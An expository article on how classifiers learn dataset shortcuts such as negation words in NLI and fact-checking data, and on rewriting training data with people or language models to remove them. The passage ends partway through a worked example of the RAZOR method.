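# Rewriting biased training data with large language models, and the errors the rewrites introduce

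## Shortcuts in training data and how rewriting removes them

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. It learns from training data, which consists of examples that are already labelled. Any feature that correlates with a label in those examples helps the classifier fit them, even if the feature is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the prediction fails when the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from images. A classifier trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to guess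 the diagnosis. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

One remedy is to have a large language model (LLM) edit the examples before training, or write altered copies of them, until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Most early work on shortcuts in text, and much of the work on rewriting, uses a single task.

### What a hypothesis gives away

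Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is neutral. The label is supposed to depend on both sentences.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which holds 570,152 such pairs. They showed about 2,500 crowd workers photo captions without the photos and asked for three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on this corpus, and it reached 89.4% accuracy. The same model trained on the hypotheses alone reached 61.6%,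 about 28 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three equally common labels.

These shortcuts come from how people write to order. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. The quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so *nobody*, *no* and *never* signal contradiction. Román Jaimes counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training hypotheses, all in contradictions. General words signal entailment because workers could quickly write something certainly true by being vaguer than the caption, for example by changing a dog to an animal or a field to outdoors. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose or a cause that the caption did not mention. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample caption had two dogs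 running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

Such artifacts inflate test scores. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group, 72.7% on the second, and 86.5% on the full test set. SNLI is not the only dataset affected. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), hypothesis-only models clearly beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six of ten NLI datasets.

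### MNLI, HANS and tests that expose a shortcut

An in-distribution test set, which is drawn in the same way as the training set, cannot reveal a shortcut because the shortcut works there too. An out-of-distribution test set is drawn differently. A challenge set is built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Work on rewriting also repeatedly uses MultiNLI, usually shortened to MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It contains 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. The training set covers only five of the genres, so there is a "matched" test on those five and a "mismatched" test on the other five. Workers wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions as for SNLI, and the same kinds of artifacts appeared. The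 hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues reached 53.9% on the matched test.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced the challenge set HANS to test their suspicion that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". They found 2,158 pairs in the MNLI training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. HANS contains 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of them entailments and half not, and the rule or a narrower version of it predicts entailment for every pair. Four models trained on MNLI classified nearly all the entailments correctly but, in most cases, under 10%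 of the non-entailments, where random guessing would get 50%.

McCoy and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size. Most of the models then scored high on HANS. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, one of the models, BERT, scored 0% on passive sentences that were true entailments. The added data still included many passive sentences with the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

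Current models are far stronger but still respond to the old cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight LLMs on new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. After every noun was deleted, all eight models kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free pairs (37 to 57%). Deleting function words such as *not* instead reversed this order in all seven models tested. On intact cue-free pairs, the eight models scored 93 to 98%, so they can draw the inference without those cues.

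### The cues that rewriting targets

Negation is the standard example because it is easy to count. Rewriters have to deal with a wider range of cues:

- Single words and phrases. SNLI has many photos of dogs, so workers who wanted a false caption often wrote about a cat, and *cat* predicts contradiction.
- Word overlap between two texts, as in HANS.
- Length. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.
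- The author's style. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a classifier that reads clinical notes from several hospitals. If one hospital sees more of a disease and opens its notes with the same boilerplate, the boilerplate predicts the disease.
- Identity terms. If abusive comments in the training data often name a religion, a toxicity classifier may flag the harmless sentence "I am a Muslim".
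- An entity's fame. Mount Everest is taller than other mountains and also more famous than most, so a model can often pick the taller of two by picking the better known, a habit that *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports tests of 22 LLMs on multiple-choice questions, in which models chose well-known wrong answers over obscure right ones.

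### Detecting, rewriting, checking, retraining

Nearly every method follows the same four steps, though some merge or skip one.

The first step is to find the cue. Researchers can count which words go with which label, train a model on half the input, or ask an LLM. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Smart Data Augmentation based on Large Language Model* (Sun, Tan and colleagues, 2025) asks an LLM to define shortcut learning, then to list as many shortcuts as it can find in a given example. But a correlation in the data does not prove that a trained model uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests directly whether a model uses a cue. It edits the cue out of an example, keeps the meaning, and measures whether the model's probability for the associated label falls. Of ten cues in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. On a sentiment task, the test found no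 cue that the model exploited, and removing the correlated cues did not help.

A language model then rewrites the text, following a prompt that usually names the cue and the label and asks for as few changes as possible. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, a study of detecting automated accounts on social media, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026) tell the language model that a tweet shows, for example, positive sentiment and comes from a bot. They ask it to change the sentiment while keeping the sentence structure and whatever marks the author as a bot.

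The third step is to check the result. If the cue is a word, a few lines of code can confirm that it is gone. Checking that the label still fits is harder and takes a person or a second model, called the judge. Ravuru and Srivastava send rejected edits back to the rewriter, with the reason for the rejection, for another attempt. A careful check also covers off-target changes, which are changes to things the rewrite should have left alone, such as tone or length.

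The last step is to train on the new data and test on both ordinary and challenge sets. Methods differ in whether they keep all the original examples. Sun and colleagues keep them and add the rewrites to the training set. Simply adding GPT-4 rewrites to BERT's training data raised accuracy on an SNLI challenge set from 53.9% to 69.9%, while accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed (82.4% to 82.7%). That challenge set is itself a reworked version of the ordinary test set, so some of the gain may come from training on reworked text. Zheng and colleagues instead replace the tweets of half the accounts in each class with rewritten ones. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size and weakens the correlation faster, but it discards genuine text.

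### Keeping the label or flipping it

A label-preserving rewrite changes the shortcut and keeps the label. A label-flipping rewrite is a small edit that changes the correct label and leaves the shortcut in place. Both can start from the same SNLI-style pair:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A boy in a large pool. | Nobody is in a pool. | contradiction |
| Label-preserving | A boy in a large pool. | The pool is empty. | contradiction |
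| Label-flipping | A boy beside a large, empty pool. | Nobody is in a pool. | entailment |

Adding altered copies of either kind to the training set is called counterfactual augmentation, because each copy shows what the text would be if one feature were different. People wrote such copies by hand before LLMs could. Feder and colleagues connect the two kinds to two properties of a good classifier. Its answer should stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, and should change when a decisive one does. To encourage the first property, training can add a penalty for differences between the model's predictions for the original and for the label-preserving copy.

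Label-preserving and label-flipping rewrites change the statistics differently. If a rewriter removes "nobody is" from half of its 1,784 occurrences in SNLI and keeps the labels, the remaining 892 are all still contradictions. The phrase is rarer but predicts the label just as reliably. To break the correlation, the rewriter would also have to add the phrase to hypotheses with other labels. Adding a copy of each original that keeps the phrase but changes the label to entailment does this. The phrase then appears in 1,784 contradictions and 1,784 entailments, so it no longer helps distinguish between those two labels, though it still rules out neutral.

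Label-preserving rewrites work better when the cue has two opposite values, such as positive and negative sentiment. Zheng and colleagues built training sets in which the bots sounded positive and the humans negative. Reversing the sentiment of half the accounts in each group balances both classes without changing any labels. On one dataset, a detector with ordinary training scored 88.4% on a test set with negative bots and positive humans. A detector trained on the skewed data scored 28.7%, and replacing half the accounts' tweets with rewrites raised this to 66.7%. The improvement depended on the cue and the dataset. On another dataset, the replacement recovered the whole loss when the cue was the tweets' topic (99.2%, against 98.5% with ordinary training), but lowered the score slightly when the cue was the human values expressed in the tweets (63.3%, against 65.9% without the replacement).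 The rewriter could not always make the requested change.

### What the alternatives cannot supply

Before researchers used language models to rewrite training data, they had other remedies for shortcuts. Reweighting gives more influence to examples in which the shortcut fails, and filtering deletes examples in which it works. Other methods change the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. One minimises the loss on the group of examples with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Another trains a second model on the shortcut alone and gives less weight to the examples that model predicts well. All these methods depend on existing examples. SNLI's training set, for instance, has no entailment that contains "nobody is", and reweighting cannot supply one. When such examples exist but are rare, reweighting relies on only a few of them. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large)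 Language Model Generalization* (2023) compares how much data reweighting and data augmentation need. *CoBA* (2025) adds that reweighting can create new biases by overemphasising irrelevant features. Filtering can too, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, because deleting every contradiction with the word *no* leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, and it then predicts those labels. The main argument for rewriting is that it can create the missing combinations of features and labels.

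Because the new examples are invented rather than observed, they can introduce new shortcuts. In the table above, *empty* replaced *nobody*. If a rewriter makes that substitution a thousand times, *empty* becomes the new sign of contradiction. Feder and colleagues warn of this problem with both human and automatic rewriters.

### Label noise and distribution shift

Label noise means examples whose recorded label is wrong. Some is present before any rewriting. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of SNLI, the majority overruled the original writer on 6.8% of those pairs, and the figure for MNLI is 5.6%. A rewriter can easily add more. If the rewriter had changed the premise above to "A boy beside a large pool", without the word *empty*, someone else might be swimming, and the label "entailment" would be doubtful.

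Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Its effect can be large even when the task stays the same. Williams and colleagues trained one model design, ESIM, separately on SNLI and MNLI and tested both versions on SNLI. The version trained on SNLI scored 86.7%, and the version trained on MNLI scored 60.7%. A rewriter can cause this kind of shift without changing any facts. For example, SNLI's workers often left out punctuation and capital letters, so a rewriter that restores them produces cleaner sentences than the model will see in the test. If it restores them more often for one label than for the others, the model can use the full stop as a shortcut for predicting that label.

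## Counterfactual edits written by people

Before language models could edit text reliably, researchers paid people to do it. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a dataset in which crowd workers rewrote film reviews and natural language inference (NLI) pairs so that the label changed. A person who understands the task should change only the words that decide the label, so researchers don't have to know in advance which shortcuts a model could learn from the data.

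### What the workers did and what improved

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,500 reviews from IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and showed each to two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers had to revise the review so that the opposite label fit, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a sports film's "worst" scene to its "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and kept one per review. The training set contained 1,707 original reviews and the same number of edited ones.

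SNLI took more work because it has three labels. For each pair, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In a separate task, they did the same with the premise, which produced four edited versions of each original pair. Three other workers checked every new pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The resulting training set held about 8,300 pairs, 6,664 of them edits. The whole project cost $10,778, at 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check.

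The edited reviews showed how much simple classifiers relied on shortcuts. A linear support vector machine using word frequencies, trained on the original reviews, scored 80.0% on original test reviews but 51.0%, about chance, on edited ones. Its most heavily weighted words included *romantic* for positive reviews and *horror* for negative ones, which describe a genre rather than an opinion. Workers had no reason to change such words, so the words stopped predicting either label once the edits were added to the training data.

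BERT's score fell much less on the edited reviews, from 87.4% to 82.2%, but BERT also gained from training on originals and edits together. BERT trained on both scored higher on edited reviews than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews (95.1% against 86.1%), but lower on original ones (88.5% against 90.2%). It also scored higher on text from other sources, with 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

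On SNLI, BERT trained on 8,300 unedited pairs scored 77.8% on the ordinary test but 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. When trained on a mixed set of the same size that included edited pairs, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. The edits also weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixed set. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

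The same workers produced the edited training and test sets under the same instructions, so some of these gains may reflect familiarity with edited text. BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp results are better evidence because nobody had edited those texts. Kaushik and colleagues ran no comparable test for NLI.

### The same edits tested on MNLI

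In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three sets: the 8,300 pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, a random sample of ordinary SNLI of the same size, and the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. They tested all the models on MNLI, whose premises come from genres other than SNLI's.

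The edited set did better than the 1,700 originals but only about as well as the ordinary sample of equal size. An earlier study of reading comprehension had reached a similar result. Writing a new pair takes a worker about as long as editing an old one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

They suspected that edited copies add too little variety. The ordinary sample contained 60,200 different four-word sequences, the edited set 42,500, and the 1,700 originals 21,500. One stress test appends "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the answer. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited set than after training on the ordinary sample or the originals alone.

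These results date from 2019 and 2020 and come from small classifiers trained on a few thousand examples. The later explanation for them applies more widely because it does not depend on who writes the edits.

### A linear model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that most texts can be edited in several ways to flip their label. For example, a premise may describe a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, with the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing *eating* to *drinking* or *two* to *three*. If every editor changes the verb, the number never changes, and a model trained on such pairs learns that numbers do not matter.

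They make this precise with a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example consists of two groups of numbers:

- Robust features, xᵣ, whose relation to the label is the same in training and in use. They follow a normal distribution with mean yμᵣ.
- Spurious features, xₛ, which play the part of the shortcut. In training they follow a normal distribution with mean yμₛ, but in use that relation can change.

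A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products. Least-squares training chooses the weights w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y). In the original data, both groups of features, xᵣ and xₛ, correlate with the label, so training gives weight to both. The desired classifier, which Joshi and He call the invariant model, uses the best weights for xᵣ and gives xₛ a weight of zero.

An edit adds a vector to the example and reverses its label. The ideal edit leaves the shortcut xₛ unchanged and shifts the robust features by −2yμᵣ, which moves their mean from yμᵣ to −yμᵣ, the mean of the opposite class. In the combined set of originals and edits, every value of the shortcut occurs once with each label, so the shortcut is uncorrelated with the label. The robust features still predict the label because they changed with it. Least squares on the combined set therefore returns exactly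 the invariant model, even though nobody told the editor what the shortcut was.

This result holds only if the edit changes all the robust features. Suppose they fall into two parts, xᵣ₁ and xᵣ₂, and the editor changes only xᵣ₁. Each value of xᵣ₂ then occurs once with each label, as the shortcut does. The classifier can't distinguish xᵣ₂ from the shortcut using the training data, so it ignores both and loses part of the real signal.

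Proposition 1 in the paper states when this loss outweighs the gain. It measures a classifier's error as the mean squared difference between its output and the invariant model's, on test data where the shortcut is unrelated to the label. It assumes that every feature has unit variance around its class mean, and that μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1, which makes the shortcut as informative as all the robust features together. Under these assumptions, training with incomplete edits gives a larger error than training with no edits if

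‖μᵣ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

Because the squared length of μᵣ is 1, the left side is the share of the robust signal that the edits change. According to the proposition, edits that change less than about 77% of it do more harm than good.

However, the threshold should be 0.5. The published proof sets the covariance between xᵣ₁ and xᵣ₂ in the test data to zero, but the two correlate because both follow the label. With that covariance included, the incompletely edited model has an error of (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), where a is the edited share. The model trained without edits has an error of 1/6, which is lower only when a is below 0.5. With ten equally informative robust features, editing four would increase the error, editing five would leave it unchanged, and editing six would reduce it.

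In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) derive a matching condition in a different way, by comparing the direction of each classifier's weights with the ideal direction. In their formula, incomplete edits do harm when the ratio of unedited to edited robust features, by strength, is larger than the ratio of the shortcut to all the robust features. If the shortcut and the robust features are equally strong, the break-even point is again one half. A weaker shortcut raises it, because removing the shortcut then helps less. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is why edits worked better for sentiment, where a few opinion words carry most of the signal, than for NLI, where many different details can decide the label.

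### Training on one kind of edit

Real sentences are not divided into features, so Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by the type of change the worker had made. A word swap replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech, and a phrase swap replaces a short phrase. The other types are insertions, deletions, changes of number and changes of negation. For each of the three most common types, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edits, then tested each model on every type. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

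| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase swaps | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word swaps improved results only on word swaps and worsened them on every other type of edit. Training on insertions lowered the negation score by 14 points, the largest drop in the table, though that test set has only 80 examples. Training on phrase swaps transferred best to other types, probably because the category is broad enough to include many kinds of change.

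The damage depends on how much unedited text remains. In a second experiment, only 700 of the 7,000 training pairs were edits, and the model trained on insertions matched the baseline on negation (both 77.3%). But in the linear model, the unedited examples that restore the neglected robust features' correlation with the label also restore the shortcut's.

A parallel experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, with 683 edits among 9,427 training examples. Training on word swaps improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes of number. Only training on negation edits lowered any scores, by two or three points on word and phrase swaps. Training on one type of edit can therefore improve accuracy on others, at least when most of the training data is ordinary text.

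Joshi and He also varied the number of edit types while holding the training set at 1,400 pairs, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. This supports their view that variety is what counts. Collecting more edits did not provide that variety. Up to about 2,000 examples, the edited data generalised better to MNLI than unedited SNLI, but beyond that the unedited data did better. Edits also helped less when the classifier was stronger. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on the same amount of unedited data. RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. A model that can already learn rare but reliable cues from ordinary examples is harmed more when edits teach it to ignore them.

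Fan and colleagues tried to fix this in training without changing the data. Their method penalises the model when the best final classifier differs between originals and edits, and when an original and its edit differ in the parts of their representations that do not affect the prediction. RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI rose from 71.0% to 72.7%. Contrary to Huang and colleagues, they found that edited data generally did better than unedited data of equal size even without their method. One of their examples shows that training on edits can lead a model to neglect useful words. A review begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". A model trained on original reviews gave it a 99% probability of being positive, while one trained on edited reviews classified it as narrowly negative. Workers had mostly changed opinion words, so the edited reviews did little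 to teach the second model how *but* affects a sentence.

### Edits that strengthened a shortcut

In the linear model, the editor never changes the shortcut, but the workers who edited SNLI often did when they made a contradiction just by adding *not*. In the original data, contradictions were already the majority of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and Joshi and He found that including the edits made that majority even larger.

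RoBERTa's accuracy fell accordingly. On Huang and colleagues' stress test, it scored 57.5% after training on unedited pairs and 49.6% after training on edited ones. On real MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the corresponding scores were 63.3% and 55.7%. The edits also raised the proportion of entailments among pairs with high word overlap, strengthening the shortcut that HANS tests. Both models scored under 10% on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, so that test could not show any further damage.

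### Edits written by GPT-3

If human edits are repetitive, a language model might supply more variety, but it might also have habits of its own. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3 did. For example, when asked to contradict the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", it wrote "My taxes are not $135."

CORE adds a search step to prevent this. For each film review, a retrieval model searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews for ones that express the opposite sentiment on a related point. The model was trained on the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. A script reduces the retrieved sentences to keywords. GPT-3 then uses those keywords to edit the original review, guided by the instructions given to the human workers and four worked examples. A similar search for the tax example led GPT-3 to write "My taxes are probably over $135".

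Dixit and colleagues added about 1,700 edits from each source to the IMDb training set and trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. The table gives its accuracy in percent on three outside datasets and on the human-edited IMDb reviews.

| Edits added | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Tweets | Yelp | Human-edited IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Human | 88.2 | 75.8 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
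| GPT-3 without retrieval | 88.4 | 75.9 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| CORE | 90.8 | 78.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

CORE's edits did better than the human ones on all three outside datasets, but worse on the human-edited reviews, where training and test data came from the same workers. The comparison between GPT-3 with and without retrieval matters most for the diversity objection, because the editor and the number of edits are the same. Retrieval gained more than two points on SST-2 and on tweets, and nothing on Yelp. The difference was larger on NLI, where the researchers added 9,500 edits to MNLI. GPT-3's own edits lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 64.4%, and CORE's raised it to 72.6%. Retrieval also cut the number of edits that worked by negation from 1,400 to 691. In these tests, more varied edits generalised better, and unvaried edits from a language model did the same kind of harm as unvaried edits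 from people.

The variety had two drawbacks. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 40% of CORE's edits did not fit their new label. The edits made up only about 7% of the IMDb training set, so roughly 3% of the set was mislabeled this way, which may be why the errors did so little damage. CORE also changed far more text than people did. The edit distance from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.51 for CORE and 0.16 for human edits of IMDb reviews. The argument for label-flipping rewrites depends on the edits leaving shortcuts in place, and an edit that replaces half a review is unlikely to leave them all.

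Retrieved sentences can also help people write more varied edits. Dixit and colleagues found this when they had crowd workers edit 200 MNLI examples with and without retrieved sentences to look at.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement for minimal edits in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They used a language model to write variants that resemble the original but allow larger changes. In some settings, these variants improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

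### Generating many edits and filtering them

*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) sought variety by generating a large number of edits. A parser splits an SNLI premise into phrases. The system blanks out each phrase in turn and asks GPT-3 to fill the gap so that the pair fits a new label. Simple rules then discard edits that rely on negation words or heavy word overlap, the two shortcuts that the human edits had strengthened. Finally, a stronger NLI model, the teacher, scores the pair before and after the edit, and the system keeps the edit only if the probability of the new label rises enough. The process produced about 75,000 examples.

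Crowd workers who saw a sample of DISCO's pairs without the originals agreed with the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the human edits. GPT-3 was worse at making contradictions and better at turning contradictions into entailments. DISCO's edits scored 0.23 on a measure of repetition that runs from 0 to 1, and the human edits scored 0.79.

Chen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI pairs, alone or with one of the two sets of edits. The model scored 78.0% on a hard subset of MNLI without edits, 79.0% with the human edits and 80.5% with DISCO's. On HANS, the respective scores were 65.8%, 65.5% and 70.1%. But DISCO added about eight times as many examples as the human set, so its higher scores could reflect the variety of its edits, their quantity or both.

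A comparison with ordinary data addresses the objection of Huang and colleagues more directly. Training on the full SNLI set of 549,000 pairs gave 78.5% accuracy on the hard MNLI subset, less than DISCO achieved with 165,000 pairs in all. The edits therefore helped more on this subset than several times as many ordinary examples did, though the full set did better on HANS (73.1%). Some of DISCO's advantage may also come from the teacher model's knowledge of NLI, which affects its choice of edits. Neither CORE nor DISCO repeated the most direct test, which is to train on some types of edit and measure accuracy on the others.

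### Newer models as editors

By 2026, researchers had compared human edits with edits from more recent open models. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits an example and a trained classifier classifies the result. If the classifier's prediction has not changed to the target label, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced its prediction, and tries again. The training experiment used OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, as the editor.

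On IMDb, iFlip's edits were as useful as human ones. The classifier scored 77.9% with no edits, 92.7% with human edits and 93.1% with the best of six versions of iFlip. On SNLI, iFlip's edits were much less useful than human ones. Adding human edits of the hypothesis raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.4%, while the best version of iFlip reached 44.1%. The gap was wider on a test set of human-edited hypotheses, where the classifier scored 57.0% with human edits and 36.9% with iFlip. The unaugmented classifier was barely above chance on SNLI, so these results come from training with very little useful data, the situation in which Joshi and He had found human edits most helpful.

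Larger open models also often fail to flip NLI labels. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B edit examples in six languages from XNLI, a translated version of MNLI. The edits changed a classifier's prediction in 34 to 51% of cases, compared with 73 to 92% when the models were asked to change a text's topic. Training on the edits had mixed effects.

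Both studies count an edit as successful when a classifier changes its answer, even if the correct label stays the same. If the classifier associates *not* with contradiction, adding *not* may be enough to change its answer, whatever the sentence then means. An editor judged this way can reproduce the negation shortcut that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had strengthened, and a classifier trained on its edits would learn the shortcut again.

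## RAZOR, which rewrites without being told the shortcut

A rewriting prompt usually names the cue to remove, so someone has to find the cue first. *RAZOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2024) skips this step. It scores every training example by how rare its words are and where they appear in the text. A language model then rewrites the highest-scoring examples and keeps their labels. The main test uses FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which negation words often predict the label.

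### FEVER and its negation cue

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or gives too little information to do either. It closely resembles NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims for the task. Annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences, then altered them, for example by negating them, replacing a name or making them more general. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then labelled each claim.

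In trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim without adding *not*. Thorne and colleagues changed the interface to highlight altered claims that contained the word, but negation still became a cue. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims carry the label "refuted", as do 88% of those of "failed to" and 90% of those of "yet to". Only about 20% of all training claims have that label. A BERT classifier given the claims without any evidence reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

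Schuster and colleagues also built a challenge set, the Symmetric Test Set, in which the claim alone does not predict the label. For each original pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label and contrary facts. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and the evidence supports it. In the new pair, he is American in both the claim and the evidence. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produces two more, both refuted, so each claim occurs once with each label. BERT trained on FEVER scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims and 58.3% on the newly written pairs. Reweighting the training data to weaken the negation cue raised the score on the new pairs to 61.6% and lowered the score on ordinary claims to 84.6%.

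*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) automated much the same construction to produce training data. It starts from a supported claim, such as that a film was shot "over 30 days". A language model changes this to "less than 10 days", which the evidence refutes. A script then makes the same substitution in the evidence, which now supports the new claim and refutes the old one. BERT's accuracy on the Symmetric set rose from 58.8% to 68.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell from 86.2% to 85.3%. Most of the gain on the Symmetric set came from the altered evidence. Adding only the original claims with altered evidence gave 67.1%, while adding only the altered claims with the original evidence gave 61.0%.

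CrossAug's design relies on the knowledge that FEVER's shortcuts are in the claims. RAZOR is meant to work without this knowledge, although in the FEVER experiment it also rewrites only the claims.

### Scoring and replacing a claim

RAZOR first turns each text into a list of numbers. For a claim d of |d| words in a dataset of |D| claims, the calculation has four steps:

1. Each word t receives a TF-IDF weight, a standard measure that is high when a word is frequent in one text and rare in the dataset: S(t) = (occurrences of t in d / |d|) × log(|D| / number of claims containing t).
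2. Each position j has a fixed vector τ(j), made of sines and cosines of j at different frequencies. The third word of one claim has the same position vector as the third word of any other.
3. The claim's feature vector is g(d) = Σⱼ S(tⱼ) τ(j) / (|d| − 1), the sum of its position vectors, each multiplied by the weight of the word that stands there.
4. The shortcut score is γ(d) = 1 − the average of cos(g(d), g(d′)) over all claims d′ with a different label.

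The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The score therefore runs from 0 to 2, and a high score means the claim's pattern of weights and positions is unusual among claims with other labels.

RAZOR selects the k examples with the highest scores. A language model receives each example's text and label and writes several new versions with the same label. For FEVER, these are new claims about the same evidence, so a rewrite can change the claim's meaning as well as its wording. In a separate session, the model then checks whether the evidence supports or refutes each new claim as the label requires. RAZOR replaces the original with the lowest-scoring version that passes. It then recalculates all the scores and repeats the process, aiming to make the feature vectors of examples with different labels as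 similar as possible.

A small example with invented two-number vectors shows one round. The dataset has four claims:

| Claim | Label | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | supported | (4, 3) | 0.60 |
| B | supported | (3, 4) | 0.56 |
| C | refuted | (−3, 4) | 0.86 |
| D | refuted | (5, 0) | 0.30 |

All the vectors have length 5, so the cosine of C and A is (−3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0, and the cosine of C and B is (−3 × 3 + 4 × 4)/25 = 0.28. The average is 0.14, which gives C the highest score, 0.86. Suppose C is the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", and the evidence states that he played for them for 13 seasons. The language model offers three rewrites:

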